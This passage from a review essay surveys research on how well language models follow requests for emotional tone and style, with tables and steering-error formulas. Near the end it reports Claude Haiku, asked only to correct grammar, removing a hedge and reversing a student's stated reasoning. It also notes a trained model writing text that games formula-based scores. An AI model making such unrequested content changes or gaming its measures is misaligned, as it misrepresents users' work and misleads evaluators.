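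The valence figures are close to the 0.38 that Kim and Khalid reached with their remedy. This may be the strongest valence the model can produce, or both regressors may compress the scores of stronger text. The arousal comparison is more informative because an EmoBank regressor can evidently give average scores well above the 0.15 of Kim and Khalid's hotter pool, and the model can write text that receives them. The prompts and regressors differed, but this supports Kim and Khalid's view that the model could write more excitedly than it does when sampled.

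A regressor trained on more emotional text would be a better test. Mendes and Martins trained theirs on 34 datasets, including ANET, a set of 120 sentences designed for psychological research. ANET's valence ratings vary almost four times as much as EmoBank's. The correlation and error that Mendes and Martins report for ANET imply a slope between roughly 0.7 and 1, so an automatic scorer can track strong valence. Fazzi and colleagues used this regressor before the gain had been measured, and observed that it is hard to get models to express strong emotion by prompting them.

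Ratings from human readers would resolve this question, but Kim and Khalid had none. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* found that readers perceived large changes in intensity, but it used an uncensored version of Llama 3, chosen because it was easier to steer than the standard one. A useful study would have people and the regressor rate the same replies at every requested level. Researchers could then divide the model's gain by the regressor's slope without relying on assumptions.

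### What a request for 1 means

A gain of 1 is the right standard only if a text can reach the ends of the scale. Buechel and Hahn defined the ends of EmoBank's scales in their instructions to raters. The highest valence means "complete happiness" and the lowest means complete unhappiness. A writer who feels as usual, for example when walking down the street, belongs in the middle. Very low arousal means being as relaxed as in a bathtub.

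A sentence's final rating is an average, usually of five people's ratings. A sentence gets a 1 only if every rater chooses the highest option. If four of five do and the fifth chooses the next one down, the rating is 0.9. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* reports that raters agreed only moderately, so almost no sentence can be expected to get a 1, however happy its tone.

People can write short texts with a stronger tone than EmoBank's mild sentences, though. Readers typically rate the valence of ANET's texts about two thirds of the way from neutral to an extreme, or 0.6 to 0.7, well above the 0.38 of the best Llama model. A score of around 0.8 might be the most we can reasonably expect for a request of 1, in which case a gain of 0.8 would be excellent.

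The combinations in Kim and Khalid's test are harder to interpret. A valence of 1 with an arousal of 0 asks for complete happiness that is neither calm nor excited. Mendes and Martins found across their datasets that very pleasant and very unpleasant texts tend to have high arousal, and when Sun and colleagues steered Llama towards either end of the valence axis, arousal also rose. The opposite request, for complete excitement that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, is even stranger. A shout of surprise might fit, but it is hard to sustain for a paragraph. The arousal gain may be low partly because the test asked for tones that rarely occur. A test that requested excitement together with joy or anger would be fairer and closer to what users want.

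The raters' instructions also affect what counts as strong. Buechel and Hahn told raters judging the writer's emotion that capitals, exclamation marks and swearing often hint at high arousal, and that sentences in the third person tend to be neutral. A regressor trained on such ratings may give higher scores to text that uses capitals and exclamation marks or describes the writer's own feelings. All three of the stronger replies that Kim and Khalid print are exclamations or comments from the speaker's point of view, such as "Ugh, that's disturbing." That style may suit a chatbot, but a newspaper that asks for a more hopeful report on autism research probably doesn't want the writer's feelings in it.

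A developer can avoid some of these problems by defining the top of the scale with an example. If a company uses the warmest email it would ever send as that example, a request for maximum warmth has a definite meaning, and people can judge whether the model's email is as warm.

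## The lean towards pleasant and calm text

Several researchers report that their models err mostly in one direction, towards text that is more pleasant and calmer than the prompt asked for. A game writer using such a model would get a friendly innkeeper more easily than a furious guard. Undershoot alone would make the angry letter and the joyful letter too mild by the same amount.

Two opposite requests are enough to separate the lean from the undershoot. Suppose the generated valence is $b + gt$, where $t$ is the requested valence, 0 is neutral and $g$ is the gain. The output misses a pleasant request $t$ by $b - (1-g)t$ and the opposite request $-t$ by $b + (1-g)t$. The average of the two misses is the lean, $b$, and half their difference is the undershoot, $(1-g)t$. For example, if a very unpleasant request comes out 1.8 steps too pleasant and a very pleasant one falls 1 step short, the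 lean is 0.4 steps and the undershoot is 1.4.

Undershoot can occur with almost no lean. Kim and Khalid's figures for their first Llama model imply a $b$ of about -0.07 on a scale from -1 to 1, slightly towards unpleasant. But that model had been trained on valence targets, which may have removed a lean it started with.

### Twelve open models and 25 moods

Fazzi and colleagues tested twelve open models that had no such training. A system prompt told each model to play a character, such as a 17-year-old Spanish woman called Ana, and described the character's mood with one of five phrases for valence and one of five for arousal. A scripted partner then said five neutral lines, and the model answered each in character. Fifty runs gave 250 replies per model. They repeated the test with example utterances in the prompt, and scored all the replies with Mendes and Martins's regressor.

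The table shows the rank correlation between requested and generated tone.

| Model | Valence | Arousal | Valence, with examples | Arousal, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Granite 3 MoE 3B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
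| Phi 3.5 3.8B | 0.29 | -0.05 | -0.03 | -0.04 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 0.26 | -0.05 | 0.27 | -0.12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| OpenChat 7B | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Orca 2 7B | 0.15 | -0.14 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

Every model followed valence better than arousal, and about half hardly followed arousal at all. Examples raised the valence correlation in nine of the twelve models but sharply lowered it in Phi 3.5, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

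These correlations can't reveal a lean, because they would stay the same if every reply were one step too pleasant. Fazzi and colleagues also report that the replies tended to have higher valence and lower arousal than the prompts requested. This is weaker evidence of a lean than it sounds, because they drew the moods at random, in proportion to how common each mood is in rated texts, so the requests didn't necessarily balance around neutral. If more requests called for excitement than for calm, the average reply would be too calm even if the model's only error was writing less extreme moods than requested.

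### What happens over twenty rounds

In their second experiment, Fazzi and colleagues had two copies of the same model talk to each other in character for 20 rounds. They tested the four best models (Llama 3, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Mistral), each in ten conversations with randomly chosen moods. When the prompt asked for negative valence, the replies were often more than two points too positive on the rating scale. The scale seems to have five points, to match the five phrases in the prompts, so a character who should have sounded very negative sounded neutral or positive. Characters who should have been excited were up to one point too calm. Replies also fell short when the prompt asked for a pleasant mood, so part of the two-point gap comes from a general tendency to express the requested emotion too weakly.

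The researchers then paired characters with opposite moods and ran ten conversations for each pairing. The table gives the gap between the two characters' average scores at the start and end of the conversation.

| Model | Happy and excited with unhappy and excited: valence gap | Unhappy and excited with neutral and calm: valence gap | The same pair: arousal gap | Happy and excited with neutral and calm: arousal gap |
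|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2.0 → 0.2 | 1.3 → 0.0 | 1.8 → 0.1 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.0 → 0.4 | 1.0 → 0.0 | 1.9 → 0.2 | 2.2 → 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.2 → 0.2 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.3 |
| Mistral | 1.9 → 1.4 | 1.1 → 0.8 | 1.7 → 0.1 | 2.0 → 0.3 |

In three of the four models, the happy and unhappy characters sounded nearly alike by the end. Gemma 2's characters had converged by round 8, while Llama 3's stayed distinct until near the end. Mistral kept most of the difference in valence in both pairings that involved an unhappy character but, like the others, lost the difference in arousal.

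In Llama 3.2, the gap between the happy and unhappy characters narrowed because the unhappy one became more pleasant, rather than because the happy one became gloomier. In one conversation printed in the paper, Alex, who should feel very negative, opens by predicting a disaster, but tells the cheerful partner "I love that about you" in the second line and pumps a fist in the air in the third. The clearest case is Llama 3.2's pairing of an unhappy character with a neutral one. Both became more pleasant and ended close to a positive mood, although neither prompt had asked for one.

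The starting scores also suggest a lean towards pleasant text. In every model, the neutral characters began 1.0 to 1.3 points above the unhappy ones but only 0 to 0.5 points below the happy ones. Part of this pattern comes from the opening greetings, which were scripted to suit each mood. The neutral and very calm greeting, "Hello there. How are you?", is already rather friendly.

One of the experiment's technical faults may exaggerate the convergence. Characters sometimes ended the conversation early and then exchanged goodbyes for the remaining rounds. In one printed example, the farewells went on for 13 more rounds, some consisting only of emojis. Two people saying goodbye sound pleasant and much alike, whatever their earlier moods. Measuring the gap just before the first farewell would show how much of the convergence happened before the goodbyes.

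People also adjust to each other's mood, so an angry customer who calms down after ten polite replies is realistic. But the prompt described the character's mood and gave no reason for it to change. A writer who needs the guard to stay furious for a whole scene would have to repeat the instruction or supply new provocations. Fazzi and colleagues didn't try either approach.

### Replies when no one has requested a tone

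A model's default tone matters because a request for a different tone has to move the text away from it. In Sahler and Jentzsch's experiment, GPT-3.5 gave far more joyful answers than unpleasant ones when the prompt named no emotion. Four other studies also examine what models write when the prompt requests no tone, so their results don't count as failures to follow a request.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 23,000 posts on climate change from Twitter and Reddit. Each model replied to every post and also continued it as if it were the author. For every emotion expressed in the Reddit comments, more than half of Gemma's replies were neutral. A neutral reply to an emotional comment is often appropriate, so the continuations are closer to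 a test of tone control. An author who starts angry would normally stay angry, but Gemma kept the anger in only 34% of cases.

But Gemma kept joy in only 10% of its continuations, so it lost pleasant emotions even more often than unpleasant ones. It also wrote angry continuations for many posts that weren't angry. Its output therefore leaned towards neutral text with some anger rather than pleasant text. Across all the models, Xu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of anger and fear. Their results section reports lower intensity than in the human posts, while their discussion says that both emotions increased in most cases. Both statements could be true if the classifier labelled more texts "anger" but with lower probabilities, which the study uses as a rough measure of intensity.

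The evidence for a pleasant default is stronger in simulated group chats. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models play people with assigned social roles, such as occupations, in a chatroom. The models' messages scored as more positive on VADER than those in two collections of human conversations, except that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did not differ significantly from one of the collections. The models also used fewer words of disagreement and negation. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, messages became steadily more positive as the group grew from five participants to 32. Bian and colleagues suggest that each participant answers messages that are already agreeable and so makes the chat more positive, which would also explain the drift in Llama 3.2's paired conversations.

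VADER tends to score longer friendly messages higher, which could account for some of the difference. The lower count of disagreement words, which doesn't depend on VADER, is also evidence of a lean towards pleasant text.

Bardol describes a "tone floor" in GPT-4, meaning that the model rarely gives negative answers however the user words the question. Negatively and neutrally worded questions each produced six negative answers out of 52, and positively worded questions produced one. Negative wording also raised the number of positive answers from 8 to 18, which Bardol calls "emotional rebound".

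A simpler explanation for the rebound is that the model may only have been correcting doubtful premises. A typical negative question was "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration. Don't you think so?" Since "positive" in this study only means affirmative, a plain statement that coffee does help concentration would count as a rebound. The floor also does not hold for sensitive topics such as justice and drugs, where Bardol's table lists 67% negative answers to negatively worded questions, although Bardol writes that wording made almost no difference there.

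In Colloca and Rezwana's *Prompting AI in Co-Creation*, 100 people wrote stories together with ChatGPT. Of their prompts, 29 were negative, but only five of the responses were. The sentiment score rose by more than 0.25 on a scale from -1 to 1 in 47% of cases, while 19% of the responses were more negative than their prompts. The abstract says that ChatGPT often amplified users' sentiment, but that should have made gloomy prompts produce even gloomier stories. These figures fit a lean towards pleasant text much better than amplification. The task encouraged pleasant text, since everyone continued the same opening about a seven-year-old girl who wants an adventure with her dog. The model was also GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

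### Models that become distressed

The strongest contrary evidence concerns two families of Google models. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as number puzzles with no solution and rejected every answer, often with only "No, that's not right. Try again." The prompts again requested no tone. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10.

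Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem" scored 6, and some of the worst replies broke down into capitals and rows of sad emojis. Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies stayed coherent but contained long apologies for its "frankly astounding inability". GPT-5.2's replies remained almost entirely technical.

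Drift over a conversation can therefore go in either direction. Fazzi and colleagues saw unhappy characters cheer up beside a friendly or neutral partner, while Soligo and colleagues saw an assistant's tone go from calm to miserable under constant rejection. A customer-service test with only friendly exchanges would miss the drift towards misery.

Asking Gemma to be calm helped only partly. When the researchers told it "You're naturally calm and centered when working through problems" and added encouragement to each rejection, the average frustration score over three turns fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more.

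### Villains who shout

Tests that ask for nasty writing show whether frontier models can drop a pleasant tone when a story requires it. The most extensive, *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), had 18 model versions play 800 fictional characters, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, o3 and GLM-4.6. Later releases may behave differently.

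Judge models listed every departure from the character's profile and gave it a severity from 1 to 5. The score for a portrayal was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T,$$

where $D$ is the total severity, $D_m$ is the worst single departure and $T$ is the number of turns the character spoke. The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. With dialogues of equal length, the drop from paragons to villains corresponds to about one extra point of severity per portrayal, the equivalent of one more minor slip. It is a consistent decline but not a collapse, and most of it occurs before the characters become villains.

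A model can score low on this test without making the villain too nice. In a scene between two scheming rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 in its reasoning mode replaced the intrigue with "open insults" and a king who "explodes with rage". The judges took points off because the characters were too openly angry for such cunning people. Yi and colleagues describe this as a common failure. In such scenes, the models failed to portray deceit but readily wrote high-arousal, unpleasant text where it didn't belong. This is hard to reconcile with a general lean towards pleasant and calm writing in these models.

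### Where the lean could come from

Bian and colleagues attribute the pleasant default to preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the answers that raters preferred. In two public collections of preference data, PRISM and UltraFeedback, they found that the preferred answers scored higher on VADER than the rejected ones. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Length may also explain part of the difference, if raters preferred longer answers.

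In something closer to an experiment, Soligo and colleagues paired 280 of Gemma's frustrated responses with calm ones to the same puzzles, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the calm ones. High-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the effect extended to ordinary text questions that were not part of the training. This result makes it plausible, but does not show, that the preferences commercial developers collect had the same effect.

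Comparing a base model, which has only learned from raw text, with its instruction-tuned version can show when in training a lean arises. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so Soligo and colleagues gave both kinds the first part of a response and scored what they wrote next. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of frustration. Instruction-tuned Qwen and OLMo expressed less than their base versions, and instruction-tuned Gemma expressed more. When the given part was still neutral, instruction-tuned Gemma expressed strong frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and none for instruction-tuned Qwen and OLMo. Later training therefore changes the default tone, but not always towards calm. The comparison can't separate the effects of preference training from those of safety training, since the tuned models had been through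 the whole process.

Part of the lean may predate any of this training. People use pleasant words more often than unpleasant ones, and a model that learns from their writing may do the same. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose small sums, on a scale from -50 to 50. Most models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people in the same kind of test rate the two about equally. A base version of Llama 3.1 405B also rated gains more strongly, with fitted ratings of 41 for winning £5 and -32 for losing it. Marks and Vollberg treat the base-model result as preliminary.

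*SoundnessBench* (2026) offers similar evidence. It asked a base and an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5 to judge research proposals. Both were too optimistic, almost equally so, and each recognised only about 19% of the unsound proposals.

These two studies measure judgements, though, and a model can judge optimistically while writing in a flat tone. The positivity of human language also doesn't easily explain why simulated chats were more positive than human ones, unless the training text was more cheerful than ordinary conversation, perhaps because of advertising and product pages.

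Yi and colleagues favour safety training as the explanation. They note that models do worst with traits such as deceitfulness and hypocrisy, which conflict with training for honesty and helpfulness, and that the Claude models rank much lower as villains than as general chatbots. But they tested no base models, and some of their figures fit this explanation poorly. The average penalty was higher for loyal paragons (3.43) than for cruel villains (3.33), although loyalty doesn't conflict with safety training. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, not the Claude models, had the two lowest scores for villains.

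In the results for named emotions described earlier, Qwen2.5 7B produced anger on request more often than sadness, and Llama 3.2 3B produced both almost every time. These results don't suggest that safety training is the main cause of a pleasant lean in tone. If it were, it should suppress anger more than sadness, because sad text rarely harms anyone.

That Llama model is also one of the four whose unhappy characters Fazzi and colleagues found too cheerful. The judge in the named-emotion test was lenient, but the contrast still suggests that the prompt's wording matters a good deal. "Always reply in anger" specifies an emotion and requires the model to sustain it. "A very negative (unpleasant) emotion" could mean grief, boredom or rage, and the prompt gave the character no reason to be unhappy. A model chatting with a polite stranger under that prompt may reasonably reply politely.

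Other evidence on wording is mixed. Yi and colleagues compared prompts beginning "You are the character of" and "You are playing the role of", and found nearly the same decline from paragons to villains, which rules out that difference in wording as the cause but not others. A strongly worded prompt can overcome a lean, but it risks creating one in the other direction. In *SoundnessBench*, a more aggressive prompt turned the optimism into excessive severity, and the instruction-tuned model then recognised 89% of the unsound proposals but only 17% of the sound ones.

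Marks and Vollberg found a gentler remedy for bias in ratings. When two of their models rated all the gains and losses in a single prompt, the bias towards gains disappeared in one and became a slight bias towards losses in the other. A developer could try the same with tone by asking for angry, neutral and friendly versions of an email together, so that the model can compare them. No one has yet reported whether this makes the angry version angrier.

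Preference training and vague prompts are the best-supported explanations so far, and they could easily work together if training sets a pleasant default that a vague request fails to change. Researchers could test this directly with an open model family such as OLMo, whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. They could give every version the same set of opening lines in opposite moods, half of them with a stated reason for the mood, and calculate $b$ from the continuations. A lean already present in the base version would come from the training text. If the lean first appears after preference training, the preferences are the likely cause. If it shrinks whenever the character has a reason to be angry, changing the prompt would be much of the remedy.

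## Tone requested together with other qualities

A shop wants its refund emails to sound warm, but also to be clear, brief and reasonably formal. A model that does well when asked only for warmth may follow the request less closely when the prompt also specifies the other qualities. It may also get the warmth right but double the length of the email. A change in a quality that the prompt did not ask to change is called a side effect.

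### Politeness with and without clarity

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, compared requests for one quality with requests for two on three open models, Llama 3.2 11B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B. The models argued for a claim, continued a short story or turned a small piece of data into a sentence, with 75 items per task. Each prompt named a quality and a level from 0 (no presence) to 4 (maximal presence). The researchers paired politeness with clarity, humour with persuasiveness, and formality with assertiveness, because earlier work treats the two qualities in each pair as distinct.

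For each item, the model wrote one text at each of the five levels. GPT-4.1 compared these texts two at a time, in both orders, and picked the one that showed more of the quality. Its choices produced a ranking, which the researchers correlated with the intended order. They ran the test with one quality alone, with a second quality held at the same level in all five texts, and with the second quality at a random level in each text. These are the rank correlations for politeness:

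| Model | Task | Politeness alone | Clarity fixed | Clarity random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | Arguments | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Stories | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Data descriptions | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Arguments | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Stories | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Data descriptions | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
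| Qwen3 14B | Arguments | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 14B | Stories | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 14B | Data descriptions | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

With five levels, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so Gemma and Qwen made few mistakes when politeness was the only request. Gemma's correlation of 0.63 is about what swapping the second and fourth levels in every set would give. When the prompt also asked for a random level of clarity, the loss was statistically significant in eight of the nine rows, all except Llama's arguments.

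Much of Gemma's loss on data descriptions comes from prompts that fixed clarity at 0. With those prompts, the correlation for politeness was 0.42, compared with 0.78 to 0.94 at the other four clarity levels. Without them, the average with fixed clarity would be 0.89 instead of 0.79. Few users would ask for a polite sentence with no clarity, and it is hard to be polite in a single sentence about which team a basketball player belongs to. Assertiveness showed the same pattern in Gemma's descriptions, with a correlation of 0.28 when formality was 0 and at least 0.74 otherwise. Gemma's arguments and stories had no such drop, so the smaller losses there are better evidence about ordinary requests.

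How much a second request weakened control also varied between pairs of qualities. Adding humour at random levels lowered the correlation for persuasiveness in Gemma's stories from 0.97 to 0.70. Adding assertiveness lowered the correlation for formality, in the same model and task, only from 1.00 to 0.96. Llama's control weakened most, and its correlation for humour in data descriptions fell from 0.73 to 0.17. Clarity was hard to control even when requested alone, with a correlation of -0.02 for Llama's arguments and 0.15 for Gemma's descriptions. Labroo and colleagues describe the drop as a fundamental limitation of control by prompting, but Qwen's small drops on stories suggest that it depends heavily on the model and the task. They tested no model above 14 billion parameters and note that larger ones may behave differently.

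Some of the loss may occur because the requested qualities conflict. People often make a request politer by making it less direct, which can also make it less clear. A human writer asked for maximal politeness and clarity would have to compromise too, but the study has no human-written texts for comparison. Only three people checked the judge, GPT-4.1. Each saw six of its rankings, all for single qualities, and rated whether they agreed, for a total score of 14 out of 18. Seeing the ranking first probably made them more likely to agree, and nobody checked the rankings from paired requests.

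### What a ranking leaves out

These correlations can't show undershoot, because GPT-4.1 judged only which text had more of a quality, not how much more. Llama's printed examples suggest that undershoot is a real possibility. When asked to argue for online privacy at five levels of persuasiveness, Llama opened all five texts with the same sentence, and most of the second sentence was the same too. The text for the highest level differed mainly in its more urgent ending, which included "The time for complacency is over". Llama's humour examples had the opposite problem, because level 0 was entirely serious but level 1 was already almost wholly jokes, several of which level 2 reused. Ranking the texts doesn't distinguish that jump from four even steps.

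A drop in rank correlation also doesn't show whether the second request lowered the gain or increased the scatter. By the formula given earlier for reversed pairs, halving the gain reverses exactly as many pairs of texts as doubling the scatter. The difference matters to developers because stronger wording might fix low gain but wouldn't fix scatter.

### Measuring the miss in two directions

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) used a measure that does show how far the text moves. They score each of a text's qualities from 0 to 1 and treat the scores as the coordinates of a point. A request to rewrite the text specifies a target point, and the steering error is the distance between that target and the model's rewrite.

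In an invented example, a user has an email with a warmth of 0.2 and a formality of 0.6, and asks for a warmth of 0.8 with the formality unchanged. The model returns an email with a warmth of 0.6 and a formality of 0.3, so it is warmer but also less formal. It misses by 0.2 on warmth and 0.3 on formality, and the steering error is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.36$.

Chang and colleagues then split the error. Let $r$ be the requested movement, here $(0.6, 0)$, and $m$ the actual movement, here $(0.4, -0.3)$. Their two measures are

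$$\text{miscalibration} = \left|1 - \frac{m \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\right|, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\left\lVert m - \frac{m \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r \right\rVert}{\lVert m \rVert}.$$

Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. The email moved 0.4 in that direction when the user asked for 0.6, so its miscalibration is 0.33. Orthogonality is the sideways distance divided by the total distance the text moved. The email moved 0.3 sideways and 0.5 in total, so its orthogonality is 0.6. The same rewrite would have scored zero on both measures if the user had asked for an email that was 0.4 warmer and 0.3 less formal.

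Miscalibration doesn't include the sign of the error, so a high score could mean that a model moved the text too little or too far. An email that overshot to a warmth of 1, for example, would also score 0.33. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and the actual movement, and doesn't measure how far the text moved.

### What strong models changed unasked

The four qualities in the experiment were reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, none of which is an emotion. The researchers chose qualities that fixed formulas can measure so they would not mistake a scorer's errors for the model's. Their formality score, for example, rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.

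The researchers took 64 texts from news articles, novels, Reddit posts and television episode summaries, and made 32 requests for each. Each request asked for changes to three of the four qualities, using "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and the standard prompt told the model to change nothing else. The researchers grouped the measured changes into the same broad steps, so a model wasn't penalised for interpreting "much" a little differently.

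Median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, against 0.770 for levels picked at random. Larger models were better at moving the right distance, with miscalibration falling from 0.667 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 in the 70B version. Side effects, measured by orthogonality, hardly improved. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model at 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested change and the actual one. A movement in a random direction among four qualities would typically score about 0.91.

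Models struggle with combined requests partly because some qualities usually go together. When the prompt asked for text that was harder to read and did not mention formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make the text more formal as well. It therefore did better on requests to raise or lower both (a median error of 0.404) than on requests to raise one and lower the other (0.535). The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the study had the same difficulty.

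In one printed example of such a miss, a model had to make a chatty post more formal but easier to read. Llama 3.1 8B replaced a remark about knowing someone from high school with "The individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". This was more formal, but the long words made the text harder to read. After further training, the same model also used longer words but cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, and so met both requests.

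### Better prompts, more attempts, more training

Chang and colleagues tried several prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when they added specific advice, such as combining short sentences, and dropped the instruction to change nothing else. Side effects stayed large under every prompt, though that instruction reduced them somewhat. It seems to make the model change the text less overall. In a related test with the same kind of prompt, the model returned the original text word for word in 135 of 1,024 cases, which avoided side effects but did not make the requested change.

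Results improved when the model wrote several versions and a scorer kept the one closest to the target, a method called best-of-N sampling. With four versions, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model's error with a single version, and an orthogonality of 0.673. The model can therefore write texts closer to the target than its usual output, but it rarely does. Each further doubling of the number of versions lowered the error by at most 0.031, so even 128 versions could not have brought it below about 0.25.

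This remedy is harder to apply to emotional tone, because a tone scorer makes mistakes that a word count does not. The problem of shared scorers described earlier would return, so a developer would need a second scorer or human readers to confirm the improvement.

Chang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs by rewarding the better ones. They limited this experiment to reading difficulty and formality, and changed one of them per request. The table gives averages on texts that the model had not seen in training. These averages aren't comparable with the medians above, because only two qualities could be disturbed in this experiment.

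| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 versions, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Rewarded for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Rewarded for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded for low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error made the model move much closer to the requested distance and stop copying. It did not reduce side effects. The paper's text reports a drop in orthogonality from 0.147 to 0.121, but in the table 0.121 is the untrained model's best-of-128 score, and the trained model scored 0.160. Rewarding only one part of the error made the other part worse. The model trained only to avoid side effects had a miscalibration above 1, which is worse than leaving the text unchanged.

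The paper's claim that training separated the two qualities needs a similar qualification. Before training, requests that went against the usual correlation had more side effects than requests that followed it (0.330 versus 0.216). After training, the two were almost equal (0.317 versus 0.322), but mainly because side effects increased for requests that followed the correlation. They barely decreased for requests that went against it.

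The trained model also learned to write text that scores well on the formulas. When asked to make a news story much more informal, it wrote "So like Natalia Kills is just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now". The adverbs and interjections lowered the formality score as requested. The rambling sentences raised the reading level from grade 9.9 to 12.6, although many readers would find the new version no harder to read. The new version also sounds gossipy and excited, a tone that wasn't requested and that no formula in the experiment measured.

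### From formality to emotion

The same geometry applies to emotional tone, since valence and arousal can be coordinates like formality and reading difficulty. A developer could use it to distinguish an email that is too mild from one that is warm enough but has become too excited.

Models probably also struggle with tone requests that go against a usual correlation. Strongly pleasant or unpleasant texts tend to be highly activated too, so the obvious concerns are requests for serene joy or quiet fury. This seems to have happened when a model turned the scheming rulers described earlier into shouting ones.

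The numbers don't apply to emotion. A tone scorer's random errors would show up as side effects even if the model caused none. Suppose a model raises warmth by exactly the 0.6 requested and leaves formality alone, but the formality scorer is off by 0.15. The measured orthogonality would be 0.24 instead of 0. Anyone who applies these measures to emotion should first score pairs of texts that readers consider equal in the unrequested quality, to measure how large a side effect scorer error alone produces.

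### Edits that add emotional words

Users who ask a model to improve a draft may not think about tone. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model. They then counted emotional words in the students' and models' revisions with the NRC lexicon, which links words to eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment.

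In general revisions, the models increased the density of positive words by 37% to 54% and of negative words by 24% to 38%, while the students' own revisions typically changed any category by less than 5%. The paper's introduction describes a rough doubling of both kinds of words, which its results don't support. The models' shifts were larger without the expert's comments, so specific feedback kept their revisions somewhat closer to the original.

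Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models recast arguments in more positive, optimistic terms. Their figures are weak evidence for that, because negative words increased too. A model's ratio of positive to negative words may have risen by as much as 24% or hardly changed, depending on where the model falls in the two ranges. The result fits a general increase in emotional vocabulary better than the lean towards pleasant text discussed in the last section.

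Even that increase may be partly due to grammar. The same revisions cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and added 57% to 90% more adjectives. A text with fewer words like "it" and more descriptive ones will contain more listed words per hundred, whether or not readers find it more emotional. The count also depends on subject matter. One student mentioned the death of a woman hit by a self-driving car, and GPT-5 mini changed this to a "fatal Arizona collision", which is arguably cooler in tone but still uses unpleasant words. The study did not ask readers how emotional the essays sounded.

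The evidence that edits make text more formal is stronger. Nouns and adjectives raise the formality score that Chang and colleagues used, and pronouns lower it. The models removed many articles and similar words, which would offset some of the increase in formality. Pronouns fell by 31% to 56% even when the models were asked for minimal edits.

Some edits changed the content as well as the tone. A student had concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps" America was not ready. Claude Haiku was asked only to correct the grammar, but it removed the "perhaps", which made the tone more confident, and reversed the student's reason by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

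The comparison with the students is a little unfair to the models, because people revising their own work tend to keep their own words, while a professional editor might change more of someone else's essay. But a student who asked for grammar corrections could reasonably complain if an editor changed this much.

### Emails that come back warmer

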